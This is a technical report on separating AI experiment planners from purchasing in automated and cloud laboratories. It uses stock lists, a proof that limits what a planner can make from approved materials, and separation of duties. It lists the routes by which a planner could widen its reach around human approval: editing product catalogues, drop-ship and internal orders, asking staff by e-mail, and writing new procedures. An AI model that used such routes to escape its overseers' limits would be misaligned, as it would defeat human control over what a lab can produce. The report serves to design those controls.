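# Separating purchasing authority from experimental planning in AI-run laboratories

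## How materials reach an AI-run laboratory

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines run them, and the results inform the next choice. The AI system that chooses the experiments is the planner. In many of these laboratories, the planner is an optimiser that picks temperatures, concentrations or compositions from a range that people set beforehand. More recently, researchers have also used large language models, which can look up procedures, write the code that drives the robots and interpret instrument measurements. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the design to Eve, a drug-screening system described in 2015 that used the results of one round of tests to select the next.

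A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers operate remotely through software. Customers of Emerald Cloud Lab, a commercial example, ship their samples to the company, design the experiment over the web and get the data back through a database, according to NIF's *Resource Summary Report* (2025). King notes that customers of such facilities can also pick from materials already on site. An AI planner can also be the customer, as OpenAI's GPT-5 in effect was when it designed experiments in San Francisco for Ginkgo Bioworks' robots in Boston, work reported in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

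The planner is only software. It can request ten millilitres of a solvent, but someone must already have bought the solvent, unpacked it and put it where a robot can draw from it. An institution can use these steps to decide which materials an AI system gets to work with.

### The planner's part in an experiment

Chemists often describe their work as a cycle of designing an experiment, making the samples, testing them, analysing the measurements and designing again. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Toronto in which people and an AI agent divided this work. The researchers wanted to know which oxidant best turns p-toluidine, a simple aromatic amine, into an azo dye. Their agent, which ran on the language model Claude Opus 5, proposed a screen of six oxidant systems available in the laboratory, each at four strengths, plus four controls,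 for a total of 28 wells (small reaction cups) on one plastic plate. Chemists reviewed the design, and people prepared the whole plate. The agent then chose the order in which an instrument would measure the wells, interpreted the spectra and ranked the oxidants.

Potassium permanganate gave by far the strongest signal. The next three oxidants gave at most about 8% of that signal. But the agent could only choose among oxidants the laboratory stocked, so no analysis in that campaign could have shown whether another oxidant would have done better.

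King considers it a basic requirement that a plan be "inventory-aware", because an experiment cannot use a reagent that is unavailable. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, make the same point in terms of decision theory. In each round, the planner selects an action from a feasible set, which is constrained by limited material, time and access to instruments.

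### One bottle, from need to use

Take a bottle of acetonitrile, an ordinary solvent (the Toronto group dissolved its p-toluidine in it), and suppose it is nearly empty.

Someone or something has to notice when a laboratory runs out of a material. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mix, bake and test powders around the clock, work stops when a starting material runs out, and a sleeping graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack alert (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*). The student can log in from bed and check the cameras, but someone has to refill the powder container in person.

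The next step is the requisition, an internal request to buy something, which commits no money until someone approves it. Galloway Lab's *Ordering*, the written instructions of a research group at MIT, describes how members make these requests. To re-order something the group already keeps, a member finds it in the inventory software, Quartzy, checks the catalogue number, price and quantity, and clicks a button that sends the request to the staff member who places orders. To request something new, the member enters the manufacturer and catalogue number, and the request goes to the same staff member. Members can also shop from suppliers' catalogues directly in Coupa, the university's purchasing system. They fill a cart, choose the account to charge, and submit the order to the department's approvers. After approval, a binding purchase order goes to the supplier.

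Approval here is mostly about money. The instructions include a warning to check which account to charge, since too many charges can trigger an audit, but the steps for ordering a new material don't include an extra check on whether the group should hold it. That is reasonable enough when human scientists make the requests, because they have presumably considered this themselves. If an AI planner made the requests, a budget-holder's approval could be the only human judgement before the laboratory acquired a substance it had never held.

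The supplier ships the bottle and a person receives it. In the MIT group, whoever comes across the package identifies the contents, stores them at the right temperature, files the packing slip and marks the item as received in Quartzy, according to Galloway Lab's *Receiving packages*. Larger institutions often route deliveries through a checkpoint before they reach the laboratory. At Berkeley Lab, central receiving staff scan the carrier's bar code, record the receipt and attach their own bar code. UMass requires all hazardous materials, which would include flammable acetonitrile, to go to one central address first. The most important check for this report is in WHO's *Receipt and storage of supplies*: the laboratory should verify that what arrived is what it ordered, and the person who receives the goods should sign for them.

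Someone must then record the bottle in the inventory database. The system in UNSW's *Receiving Replenishment Order* shows the details of a chemical container on receipt and prints a barcode for it, although the user can choose not to create a container record, as for laboratory consumables. Quartzy leaves more to the user. *Use the mobile app to receive requests* lists three options: add nothing to the inventory, update an existing item, or create a new one. This choice has large consequences if a planner relies on the database to determine what is in stock. The planner will leave out a bottle that nobody records, and a person who creates a new item may have made a material available to the planner without anyone having decided that it should be.

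The last step is loading the robot. King writes that a liquid-handling robot may do the transfers by itself, while a human technician loads plates, opens packages, replaces tips and sorts out faults. The robot draws from the position its program specifies, whatever is there. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (2026) describes this manual set-up as prone to errors, because nothing confirms that the reagents and plates on the robot's deck match what its program specifies. One tool, DeckCheck, compares images pixel by pixel and cannot flag certain missing tubes or a plate rotated by 180 degrees.

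Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* reports that the overwhelming majority of experimental work in 2025 was done by hand at the bench. Ginkgo sells the alternative, so it has a reason to stress the point, but the other accounts are consistent with it, at least for buying, unpacking and loading materials. In laboratories like these, the planner does not buy materials, because nobody has connected it to the purchasing system. This is weak protection, since purchasing systems already consist of search boxes, carts and submit buttons, and an agent that can operate a mass spectrometer can probably operate those too. A laboratory that wants purchasing to stay separate from planning therefore has to separate them deliberately.

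### The stock list and the inventory bound

The stock list sets out which materials the laboratory may hold, by identity, grade (roughly, purity) and maximum quantity. An entry might read "acetonitrile, LC-MS grade, at most ten litres". A separate inventory database records what the laboratory currently has. A material on the stock list is a listed material even when the shelf is empty, and buying more of it is replenishment. Any other material is a new material. A cloud laboratory's stock list has to cover what customers ship in as well as what the operator buys, because the robots can reach both.

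The inventory bound is the limit that the available materials place on what a planner can make. A planner with only ethanol, acetic acid and a little sulfuric acid as a catalyst can make ethyl acetate, a common solvent, by heating the three together. It cannot make benzyl acetate, a jasmine-scented perfume ingredient, because it has no benzyl alcohol. Adding one bottle of benzyl alcohol to the stock would make that possible, while adding ten more bottles of ethanol would not.

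The limit on what a laboratory can make is harder to see than its list of materials. If potassium permanganate replaces acetic acid on the list, a laboratory with ethanol can still make ethyl acetate, because permanganate can oxidise some of the ethanol to acetic acid, which then reacts with the rest. An exact limit therefore has to cover the whole reachable set, which is everything the laboratory can make from the given materials with the given operations in any number of steps.

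Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Building Labs* that existing self-driving laboratories can run only the procedures people built them for, which limits what a planner can do even with a full stock of materials. To remove this restriction, they present a laboratory that designs and configures its own equipment layout, robot skills and workflows for a given scientific goal, and can even start from an empty room. The further this work goes, the less anyone can rely on equipment to limit the planner, and the more those limits depend on which materials it has.

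### Why limit materials as well as reviewing plans

The obvious alternative is to have a person read every plan before the machines run it. This works for a single plate of 28 wells, and the Toronto chemists did it, but it gets difficult as the number of experiments grows. NPR's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* reports that GPT-5's work with Ginkgo involved more than 30,000 experiments in six months, or roughly 165 a day. At two minutes each, reading them would take five and a half hours a day. (In practice a reviewer would read designs for whole plates, which is quicker but also easier to skim.) *AEGIS* (2026), a paper about checking robot protocols, argues that no human can audit every well at scale. The paper addresses corrupted data rather than unwanted products, but the reviewer's problem is the same.

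Laboratories are already moving from approving each step to approving limits in advance. In the Toronto campaign, a researcher approved the objective, the method, the permitted wells and a budget of injections once, and the agent then worked within those limits without asking again. The agent's longest stretch without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. Software checks refused or deferred 12 of its requests over the campaign, for reasons such as a full instrument queue. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these checks control which actions reach the instrument but do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous. A stock list, also approved once, fills part of that gap by limiting which chemicals the agent can use.

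Plan review has a second weakness that adding reviewers would not fully fix. King warns that a planner may combine individually permissible operations into an unsafe sequence, and a reviewer who sees only one day's plan would struggle to notice. The inventory bound applies over any number of steps, so it still holds when the work is split across days.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, recommended basing access on permission rather than exclusion. If a system has to recognise what to refuse, a mistake tends to let something through, and nobody may notice. A mistake in recognising what to allow tends to block something legitimate, and the person it blocks complains. Plan review is usually of the first kind, since the reviewer is looking for a reason to refuse. A stock list is of the second kind, so if it omits a buffer that the biochemists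 need, they will quickly report it.

Even with a stock list, a person or a system still has to review plans and judge whether they are sensible. Ordinary solvents, acids and oxidants have many uses, and two listed materials can react violently with each other. The list also blocks good ideas along with bad ones, since a planner whose results point towards an unlisted reagent cannot follow them up by itself.

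### Separation of duties

A stock list limits a planner only if the planner cannot add to it. Keeping experimental planning separate from control of the list is an example of separation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no single party can both start and complete a sensitive action.

Saltzer and Schroeder gave an early statement of the idea in computer security, calling it separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because its owner can give the keys to different people, organisations or programs, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. They credited Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this applied to computers, and gave the bank safe-deposit box as a familiar example.

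Accountants had long worked the same way. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought their practice into computer security in 1987, with a paper comparing military and commercial policy. Several professional and government bodies sponsored a workshop in response that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Clark and Wilson argued that most commercial systems need accurate records more than secret ones. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* gives the example of an inventory, where someone can count the stock and check it against the computer's records. One of Clark and Wilson's own examples was a purchase. If different people authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment, none of them can single-handedly pay an invented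 company for goods that never came.

Laboratory software already offers a simple way to separate using materials from ordering them. LabArchives' *For Lab Members* suggests creating a role called "Interns" for people who should be able to use items but not place orders. A planner that may not buy materials is in the same position as an intern who can take acetonitrile from the shelf but cannot order more.

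Accountants separate duties to catch false purchases, so a laboratory has to adapt their system to control what its AI planner can make. Suppose the planner requests a new reagent, a budget-holder approves it, the right bottle arrives and the laboratory pays the supplier. The purchase would pass an audit, but the planner can now make things it could not make the week before. If the inventory is meant to limit what the planner can make, the separation of duties must cover the decision to admit a new material as well as the decision to pay for it.

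Access controls also have to cover the rule itself. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that finding out whether a user can access a file means checking whether the user can change the file's permissions, then whether the user can change who may change them, and so on. The Toronto campaign had a gap of this sort. About 20 minutes after approving a limit of 20 injections, the researcher raised it to 30 so that every well would be measured. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made directly in the campaign record, outside the approval step. The purpose was harmless and a human had asked for the change, but a stock list that can be edited in the same way is only as secure as the access controls on the record that holds it.

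Anyone who sets up or judges such a rule therefore needs to know whether the separation preserves the inventory bound when people approve requests in a hurry, software reorders stock and suppliers sometimes send the wrong bottle. They also need to know how much it slows the research, since a planner can go from one set of results to the next in about an hour, while a new material may take days to arrive.

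## When separate purchasing preserves the inventory bound

The inventory bound has a short proof under certain assumptions. Those assumptions need more attention than the proof because a laboratory can violate them during routine work.

### The bound and its proof

Let S₀ be the starting stock. It contains every material in the laboratory on the first day and every listed material that is out of stock, since a replenishment order could bring it back. Let A be the set of new materials that people approve later. Let O be the set of operations the laboratory can carry out, such as mixing, heating, filtering and distilling. Each operation uses some materials and produces others, including by-products.

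For any collection of materials X, the reachable set R(X, O) is the smallest set that contains X and is closed under the operations. "Closed" means that if everything an operation needs is in the set, then everything it produces is in the set too.

The claim is that everything in the laboratory always belongs to R(S₀ ∪ A, O), where S₀ ∪ A is the starting stock together with the approved additions.

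The proof is by induction, and shows that the claim is true on the first day and that no single event can make it false. On the first day the laboratory holds only materials from S₀, which are in the reachable set by definition. Suppose that everything in the laboratory is in the set before some later event. If the event is a delivery, it contains a listed material or an approved addition, which belongs to S₀ ∪ A and is therefore in the set. If it is an operation, the inputs come from the laboratory and so are in the set, and the outputs are too because the set is closed. Using something up or throwing it away only removes materials. The claim therefore remains true after any number of events.

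Putting products back into stock does not weaken the result. A planner might make an ester on Monday, store it, and use it as a starting material on Thursday. The ester was already in the reachable set on Monday morning, along with everything the laboratory could make from it.

The claim holds in a real laboratory only if S₀ also includes things nobody orders, such as air and tap water, and O includes leaving things on a shelf. Benzaldehyde in a half-empty bottle slowly reacts with oxygen in the air to form benzoic acid, so a laboratory that stocks benzaldehyde effectively stocks benzoic acid as well.

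The bound limits which substances the planner can make, but not how much of them. One litre of ethanol can give at most about 1.5 kilograms of ethyl acetate, however much acetic acid is available. But if software restocks both whenever they run low, the planner can keep making ethyl acetate indefinitely. The bound doesn't limit concentration either, because a laboratory that can evaporate or distil can often turn a dilute solution into a stronger one without adding any new substance. Limits on amounts have to come from the maximum quantities on the stock list and limits on orders.

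How much the bound rules out also depends on the approvals. The proof holds for any A, but if A contained every item in a supplier's catalogue, the theorem would rule out very little.

### An example with esters

Suppose a laboratory stocks ten carboxylic acids, ten primary alcohols such as ethanol, and sulfuric acid as a catalyst. Heating any of the carboxylic acids with any of the alcohols and the catalyst gives an ester, a type of compound that includes many fruit flavours. The laboratory can therefore make 10 × 10 = 100 esters.

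An eleventh acid can react with each of the ten alcohols, so it adds ten esters. An oxidant such as potassium permanganate can add far more, even though it is not an ingredient of any ester. It can turn other primary alcohols into acids, just as it turns ethanol into acetic acid. If the ten alcohols give ten acids that the laboratory did not already have, the laboratory can combine 20 acids with ten alcohols, and the number of possible esters doubles from 100 to 200.

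The table shows a few possible additions to the same starting stock. It assumes that each addition, and each acid or alcohol that comes from it, is new to the laboratory.

| Addition to the starting stock | Acids available | Alcohols available | Esters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| One acid | 11 | 10 | 110 |
| Ethyl acetate | 11 | 11 | 121 |
| An oxidant | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| An oxidant and one alcohol | 21 | 11 | 231 |

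Ethyl acetate is in the table because laboratories usually buy it as a solvent. Heating it with water and an acid catalyst splits it into acetic acid and ethanol. One bottle of solvent therefore supplies both an acid and an alcohol, and adds 21 esters (counting ethyl acetate itself).

The effect of an addition also depends on what else is in stock. An eleventh alcohol adds ten esters without the oxidant but 31 if the laboratory already has it, because the alcohol also becomes an eleventh new acid. Someone who approved an alcohol in March therefore cannot assume that approving a similar one in June would have the same effect. With *m* acids and *n* alcohols, the laboratory can make *mn* esters. Another acid adds *n*, and an oxidant adds up to *n*², or up to 900 esters in a laboratory with 30 alcohols.

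These figures count only esters. They leave out the ten new acids that the oxidant produces, the intermediate aldehydes, and the products of the many other reactions a real laboratory could run. But the reachable set is an upper limit. Some of the reactions would fail or give too little product to be useful, so a planner might never make most of the set.

### Four conditions

The bound protects a laboratory only if the planner cannot change the stock list, deliveries match what people ordered, the operations stay fixed, and approval does not depend on the planner's word alone.

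If the planner can change the stock list, it decides what goes into A. The theorem is still true, but it now limits the planner to materials that the planner has chosen. A planner could change the list without intending to evade a rule. Emerald Cloud Lab's *OrderSamples*, the documentation for the function that places orders, describes an error message for materials with no valid product listing, which includes an instruction to create one. According to Emerald Cloud Lab's *UploadProduct*, the user can supply the web address of a product page at Sigma-Aldrich, ThermoFisher or Fisher Scientific, and the software creates the record from it. An AI agent that responds to error messages by trying the suggested fix, as coding agents routinely do, would add the product. If a laboratory treats the operator's catalogue as its stock list, and its planner can use this function, the planner controls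 the list.

When a delivery does not match the order, the proof fails because a material that is neither listed nor approved has entered the laboratory. Suppose the laboratory orders butan-1-ol, which is on its list, and the supplier sends pentan-1-ol, which is not. The laboratory can now make ten esters outside the reachable set. The planner would at first believe it was making butyl esters, but if it can read mass spectra, it might notice that its products are all 14 mass units too heavy, work out what is in the bottle, and plan experiments that use it. The damage is usually limited to what one wrong bottle makes possible, which is much less than a planner could do by editing the list. Emerald's order function lets users set how far the amount received may differ from the amount expected, which would help with a half-empty bottle but not with the wrong alcohol. Catching the wrong alcohol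 requires checking what the material is, and a later section covers checks on arrival.

#### When the operations change

The inventory bound can also grow without a purchase if the laboratory finds new ways to use what it has. In autumn 2026, Bai and colleagues reported several cases in which AI agents developed new procedures on existing equipment. In one, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had to make quantum dots, tiny fluorescent crystals, from cadmium sulfide. It used read-only connections to find out what the instruments could do, then wrote a 236-command program for a liquid-handling robot. A robotic arm then carried the plate to a sealing machine and on to an optical reader. In another, the agent started with an assembled machine for light-driven chemistry and its published description and control software. It built a model of the machine's 28 fluid channels in about 90 minutes, tested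 the model against the real flows, and then ran ten reactions.

The agents also made a missing piece of equipment, a vial holder for a device that stirs samples under a lamp. The system designed the holder and made it on a 3D printer, and a robotic arm fitted it. The printer's plastic is part of the laboratory's stock, so in this case the stock also affected which operations the laboratory could perform.

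People were closely involved in both experiments. In the quantum-dot experiment, an operator approved the plan, and people bought the chemicals and prepared the stock solutions by hand. Experts supervised the work on the light-driven reactions. Both experiments followed published chemistry, so neither shows an agent using new procedures to make something its supervisors had not anticipated. But they show that O can change while the stock list stays the same. The system also saves successful procedures as reusable skills, so O will tend to grow.

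In the ester example, adding a procedure could double the number of products. Chemists often keep potassium permanganate to stain otherwise invisible compounds on thin-layer chromatography plates. Suppose it was on the stock list from the beginning, but the laboratory had no procedure for oxidising alcohols with it. The planner could make 100 esters. If an agent then wrote an oxidation procedure for the heated stirrer already used to make the esters, the planner could make 200 esters without a purchase request.

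One solution is to define O from the start to include everything the equipment could physically do, whether or not anyone has written the procedure. This makes the reachable set much larger, but new programs no longer change it. Only new equipment does, and a 3D printer would count as a way to get new equipment. The alternative is to require sign-off for a new type of operation, as for a new material. *Self-Building Labs* describes a mechanism that could help. Its system recorded a digital fingerprint of its finished liquid-handling program, and the software in front of the robot was set to reject any altered version. A laboratory could use the same method to allow only approved procedures to run, as long as someone has considered what each procedure adds to the reachable set.

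The approach in *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job* (2025) would make it more obvious when people could do this. Its agents operate robotic instruments at shared research facilities. Someone has to teach them a new instrument or procedure before they can run it by themselves, and a laboratory could ask for sign-off at that point. But the agents store and reuse instructions from human users, so one lesson can have a lasting effect.

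#### When approval rests on the planner's word

Suppose the planner requests potassium permanganate for "cleaning glassware". Chemists do use it for that, so the request is accurate, and a busy approver could reasonably sign it. The laboratory could then make another 100 esters. The planner may not have intended this or even worked it out.

Here two parties take part in the decision, as separation of duties requires, but all the information comes from one of them. If the approver accepts whatever the planner writes, the planner in effect chooses A, just as if it could edit the list. The approver needs at least one independent source on what the material is, such as the supplier's data sheet, and a way to find out what it would make possible in combination with the existing stock. The section on human approval covers whether people with these resources make good decisions.

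### Every way a material can get in

The proof assumes that every arrival is a listed material or an approved addition. The first step in setting up a rule is therefore to list every way that materials enter the laboratory, because nobody checks an unlisted route. A cloud laboratory is a convenient place to start because many of its routes are functions that users can call, each with a documentation page. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Sample Shipments* lists the functions for buying materials and shipping them in and out. The table combines these functions with routes that any laboratory might have.

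| Way in | Example | Emerald Cloud Lab function or setting |
|---|---|---|
| Order from a supplier | A bottle of acetonitrile | OrderSamples |
| Order from the operator's own stock | A buffer already in the building | OrderSamples, as an internal order |
| Automatic or scheduled reordering | Gas cylinders every month | Inventory records |
| Delivery that the user ordered elsewhere | An enzyme sent directly by its manufacturer | DropShipSamples |
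| Shipment from the customer's laboratory | A plate of samples | ShipToECL |
| Outsourced synthesis | A made-to-order peptide | DropShipSamples, from a service company |
| Products kept after an experiment | An ester from last week | Storage settings for each experiment |
| Transfer from another laboratory | A borrowed bottle of toluene | None |
| Staff acting on a request | A technician fetches a reagent | None |
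| Materials that predate the list | Old bottles at the back of a cupboard | None |

#### Whether a person checks an order at Emerald Cloud Lab

The OrderSamples function records an order to buy a specified amount of a material. If a person checked the order before the purchase, a customer might decide it was safe to let a planner use the function.

The documentation does not describe such a check. The function's error messages deal with discontinued products, incomplete product records, wrong units and containers that are too small, and none concerns approval. Emerald Cloud Lab's *ValidOrderSamplesQ* describes a way to test an order for the same kinds of problem before placing it. The fields of an order record, listed in Emerald Cloud Lab's *Object[Transaction, Order]*, include the user who created the order, the date the order went to the supplier and the experiments waiting for it, but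 there is no field for an approver. An order generated by software can have no creator.

Experiments, by contrast, have a separate confirmation step. According to Emerald Cloud Lab's *Experiment Tracking And Management*, an experiment can wait in a cart until a user confirms that it should run, while the index of purchasing functions has no equivalent for orders. (Confirming an experiment is also a function, so software could presumably do that too.)

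Still, none of this rules out a human check. According to Emerald Cloud Lab's documentation for *CancelTransaction*, users can cancel an order only while it is pending, so there is some stage after the call when the order can still be stopped. An error message in *OrderSamples* also refers to Emerald placing the order on the user's behalf. It is unclear from the documentation whether a member of staff reviews each pending order at this stage or software passes it straight to the supplier.

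Emerald Cloud Lab's *ECL Terms of Service Agreement* (2023) adds other safeguards. It allows only human beings to use the service and forbids several kinds of automated access without written permission. Taken literally, these terms would keep an AI planner from placing orders, although a customer could ask for permission, or a person could pass on the planner's orders. Emerald also reserves the right to inspect materials and refuse experiments, and it requires legal documents for restricted substances. If a customer wants to send a potentially hazardous substance that is not yet in the database, Emerald certifies the new database entry before accepting it.

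These safeguards protect Emerald's building and staff and help it comply with the law. They don't enforce an individual customer's stock list, so an eleventh alcohol would probably pass all of them. A laboratory whose planner works through a service like this should ask the operator who releases orders and what that person checks. Until it has an answer, it should assume that calling the function buys the material, and should not give the planner access to it.

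#### Routes around the order function

Restricting OrderSamples alone would not preserve the inventory bound. Emerald Cloud Lab's *DropShipSamples* describes a function for tracking deliveries of items that a user has ordered directly from another company. These purchases take place outside Emerald's system, so requiring approval for Emerald orders would not cover them.

Customers can also send materials from their own laboratories. According to Emerald Cloud Lab's *ShipToECL*, Emerald measures a sample's mass or volume on arrival if the customer does not give it. But the contract relies on the customer to disclose the sample's identity truthfully. If the planner fills in the shipping details, the database's record of the material may again depend on the planner's word alone.

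An internal order doesn't require a delivery. Emerald Cloud Lab's *SyncOrders* describes how the software fills these orders from Emerald's own stock by changing a sample's owner in the database, sometimes after measuring out a portion. A customer who allows internal orders should therefore include in S₀ everything Emerald stocks, even if the customer's own shelf holds only a few bottles. That could make the reachable set very large. To prevent this, the customer's stock list has to apply to internal orders as well as outside purchases.

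Automatic reordering is easy to overlook because a person may authorise it only once. Emerald Cloud Lab's *ValidUploadInventoryQ* includes examples of records that reorder a single product, a kit or a prepared solution when it runs low. Some universities have standing orders for gases. Under Tufts University's *Biomedical Engineering Purchasing Policy*, one room gets twelve tanks of carbon dioxide on the first Monday of each month, and another gets two tanks of liquid nitrogen on the 1st and 15th. These arrangements preserve the bound as long as they cover only listed materials. The risk depends on who can create or edit them, because changing the product on a standing order could bring in an unlisted material with every delivery.

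Kits are another complication, because one catalogue number covers several materials. A stock list that names only the kit could leave out a reagent that the planner can use separately, so the list should include each component.

The catalogue of suppliers needs protection too. According to Emerald Cloud Lab's *UploadCompanySupplier*, a user adding a supplier must provide a name that is not already in the database and at least one of three other details: a telephone number, a website, or whether the company has gone out of business. This is enough for keeping records, but a supplier's presence in the database does not mean that anyone has checked that it is reliable, or that it exists. The same is true of companies that make materials to order, for which Emerald Cloud Lab's *UploadCompanyService* requires a name and either a website or a telephone number.

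#### Routes that involve no ordinary purchase

Outsourced synthesis can bring in materials that the laboratory cannot make itself. The outside company's stock and operations are not part of the theorem's S₀ or O, so the laboratory has to treat each product as a new material that needs approval, even if the laboratory supplied all the ingredients. Ginkgo Cloud Lab, for example, sells protein production and purification online, and its website provides an address for software to connect to, labelled "agent-api". A planner with access to a service like this could obtain a protein without buying anything that looks like a reagent.

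Made-to-order materials are also difficult to list. At MIT, Galloway Lab asks its members to record reagents in its inventory software but makes an exception for oligos (short pieces of DNA made to a customer's specification) and for plasmids (small rings of DNA) from the repository Addgene. This saves a human research group some tedious data entry, but a planner's limits would omit these materials if they were based on the inventory database. A single entry for "oligos" would be too broad, because there are about 1.1 trillion possible sequences just 20 letters long. The list would need to name individual sequences or a narrower group that someone has considered.

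Products from earlier experiments are less of a concern because, as the proof shows, keeping them does not enlarge the reachable set. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Object[Protocol]* includes settings for whether to store the samples an experiment produces and whether to keep leftover portions. Keeping products does make long syntheses more practical, since the planner can stop halfway and continue later, so inconvenience is a weaker safeguard against such syntheses. Products also need accurate labels, or the laboratory will lose track of what it has.

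The argument about retained products applies only within one laboratory. If a neighbouring group lends the laboratory a bottle, the contents may be outside the laboratory's reachable set, whether the neighbours bought them or made them, so each transfer needs the same approval as a purchase. If two groups share materials too freely for this to work, they should calculate a single bound from their combined stock and operations. The combined set can be much larger than the two separate sets put together. For example, if one group has ten acids and no alcohols, and the other has ten alcohols and no acids, neither can make any esters alone, but together they can make 100.

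S₀ has to include old bottles, whether or not anyone remembers ordering them. The only reliable way to find them is to search the cupboards before the rule takes effect, because a database compiled from purchase records will not include a bottle that a former student left behind.

Finally, the planner can ask a person to get the material. At Biosustain, a research centre at the Technical University of Denmark, scientists submit requests and a procurement team does the buying, as described in Biosustain's *Submit a lab material order*. Anyone who already has a supplier's quote can e-mail it with a project number and a task number. A planner with an e-mail account at such an organisation could start a purchase without access to the purchasing system. It might also ask a technician to bring over a reagent from the next room. In both cases, the person who acts may treat the request as routine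 and assume that someone else has already decided whether the laboratory should have the material. Staff who buy, fetch or load materials therefore need access to the stock list and clear instructions to refuse anything not on it until they have seen the sign-off.

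## Dividing ordering powers and enforcing the division in software

A rule that the planner may not buy materials doesn't settle which steps of the ordering process it may carry out. It could suggest a material, fill in the request form, or reorder solvents the laboratory already keeps. The table lists five powers a laboratory could grant the planner, from the least independence to the most.

| Power | What the planner can do by itself | How a new material gets in |
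|---|---|---|
| Fixed stock | Use listed materials | It doesn't |
| Suggestions | Name a material it would like | A person decides to order it |
| Requisitions | Submit a purchase request | An approver accepts the request |
| Reordering | Buy more of a listed material | It doesn't |
| Budget | Buy anything up to a spending limit | The planner chooses it |

Ranking these powers by their effect on the inventory bound gives a different order. A planner that reorders acetonitrile without asking anyone adds nothing to A, the set of approved new materials, while one that can only make suggestions could add a great deal if people usually agree with it. A laboratory could therefore sensibly allow reordering but refuse requisitions for anything new.

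With a fixed stock, A is empty. The Toronto agent worked this way when it built its screen from the oxidants already in the laboratory. How much a fixed stock limits research depends on the kind of research. For *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (2026), Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues interviewed 18 experts in industrial research about AI tools. One materials-science group estimated that about three-quarters of formulation work recombines known components with small variations. A fixed stock would rarely hinder that work, but it could block much of the remaining quarter.

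Strickland and colleagues distinguish conversational authority, which covers interpreting goals and proposing actions, from execution authority, which determines what runs. A planner that suggests materials has only conversational authority. Writing a requisition goes a little further, because the approver receives it complete, whereas someone acting on a suggestion has to look up the product and may notice something about it.

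The timing of approval for requisitions also matters. *Flowr* (2026) describes a system for supermarket chains in which an AI agent drafts purchase orders from stock levels and demand forecasts. The agent passes each draft to a second agent, which sends orders to suppliers, and at the same time shows the draft to a person for approval. It is unclear from the description whether the second agent waits for that approval. In a laboratory, an ordering agent that doesn't wait can buy new materials before anyone has approved them, even if the system has an approval screen.

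A planner restricted only by a budget itself chooses A. The budget limits how much it can buy, but many cheap reagents would greatly enlarge the reachable set.

### The case for letting agents order

Some researchers want agents to order reagents as a normal part of an experiment. Hartung (2025), in *AI, agentic models and lab automation for scientific discovery*, describes giving an agent a desired product and safety constraints. The agent then looks for ways to make the product, orders reagents, books equipment, runs the experiments and adjusts the conditions until the yield is high enough. Hartung, a toxicologist at Johns Hopkins University, attributes this design to ChemCrow, an early chemistry agent. He does not explain how the ordering works or who approves it. He thinks this lets scientists leave the drudgery to machines and concentrate on interpretation and ethical oversight.

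*Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the laboratory quickly becomes the bottleneck when an agent proposes experiments. A human scientist might propose a handful of follow-up experiments a week, while an agent can produce hundreds of variants an hour. The paper does not discuss purchasing, but waiting for reagents makes the bottleneck worse. One department at the University of California, Irvine, tells its members to allow up to two weeks for processing a catalogue order and up to four weeks for other orders (*UCIBuy Purchasing Guidelines/Workflow*, 2026).

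These are good reasons to automate ordering, but they don't require the planner to choose what enters the laboratory. Much of the delay at Irvine comes from administrative reviews, and a laboratory could speed those up while keeping one sign-off for new materials. Software could also handle all the paperwork for listed materials without affecting the bound. Yang and colleagues combine wide freedom for agents with strict limits. They want the laboratory's software to enforce safety deterministically, partly to protect against "misaligned, erroneous, or malicious scientists".

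Hartung puts more weight on transparency and calls for researchers to report details such as prompts and tool calls (an agent's requests to other software). Such records would help establish why an agent ordered something, but the planner might already have used the item by the time anyone read them.

### How e-procurement connections work

Universities and companies often connect their purchasing systems directly to suppliers. A "punchout" catalogue is a supplier's website that a buyer opens from inside the purchasing system. At UC Irvine, the items in the buyer's cart then appear in a requisition in the university's finance system.

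The purchasing system and the supplier's system exchange structured messages, often in a format called cXML. The purchasing system requests a shopping session from the supplier, which later returns the contents of the cart, but neither message places an order. The purchasing system then applies its approval rules and, if the request passes, sends the purchase order in a separate message. The supplier can reply with a confirmation, a shipping notice and an invoice.

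The supplier's software checks that the order message comes from the buyer's organisation, but it relies on the buyer to have the right approvals. The credentials for sending order messages must therefore stay inside the purchasing system, where the planner cannot read or use them.

#### What approval rules look at

Thermo Fisher's *eProcurement Manager*, a purchasing system for laboratories, lets customers set several levels of approval based on the dollar amount and restrict purchases to approved suppliers. These rules help control spending, but they do not compare an order with a stock list. A small bottle of potassium permanganate usually costs less than a case of high-purity acetonitrile. A rule based on price could therefore send an order for acetonitrile to a manager even though it is on the list, and let through the permanganate, an oxidant new to the lab.

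Rules based on product categories have a similar weakness. At UC Irvine, anyone ordering outside the catalogues has to choose a category code for each item, such as "Biochemicals" or "Gases", and a single code can cover thousands of substances. To enforce a stock list, the purchasing system has to compare the supplier's exact product number with the numbers people have approved.

The human reviews at Irvine come closer. The lead researcher must approve every purchase in advance, but catalogue orders go from the laboratory to a procurement analyst, then a finance analyst, then the procurement office, and the guidelines describe no point at which the software checks for that approval. This may work well enough for students, who have to answer to the lead researcher afterwards. But if a planner used a student's login, all three reviewers might assume that the lead researcher had agreed to the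 request.

Thermo Fisher's system also offers a "three-way match", which compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record before payment. Like an audit, it would not flag a new reagent ordered by the planner if the right bottle arrived.

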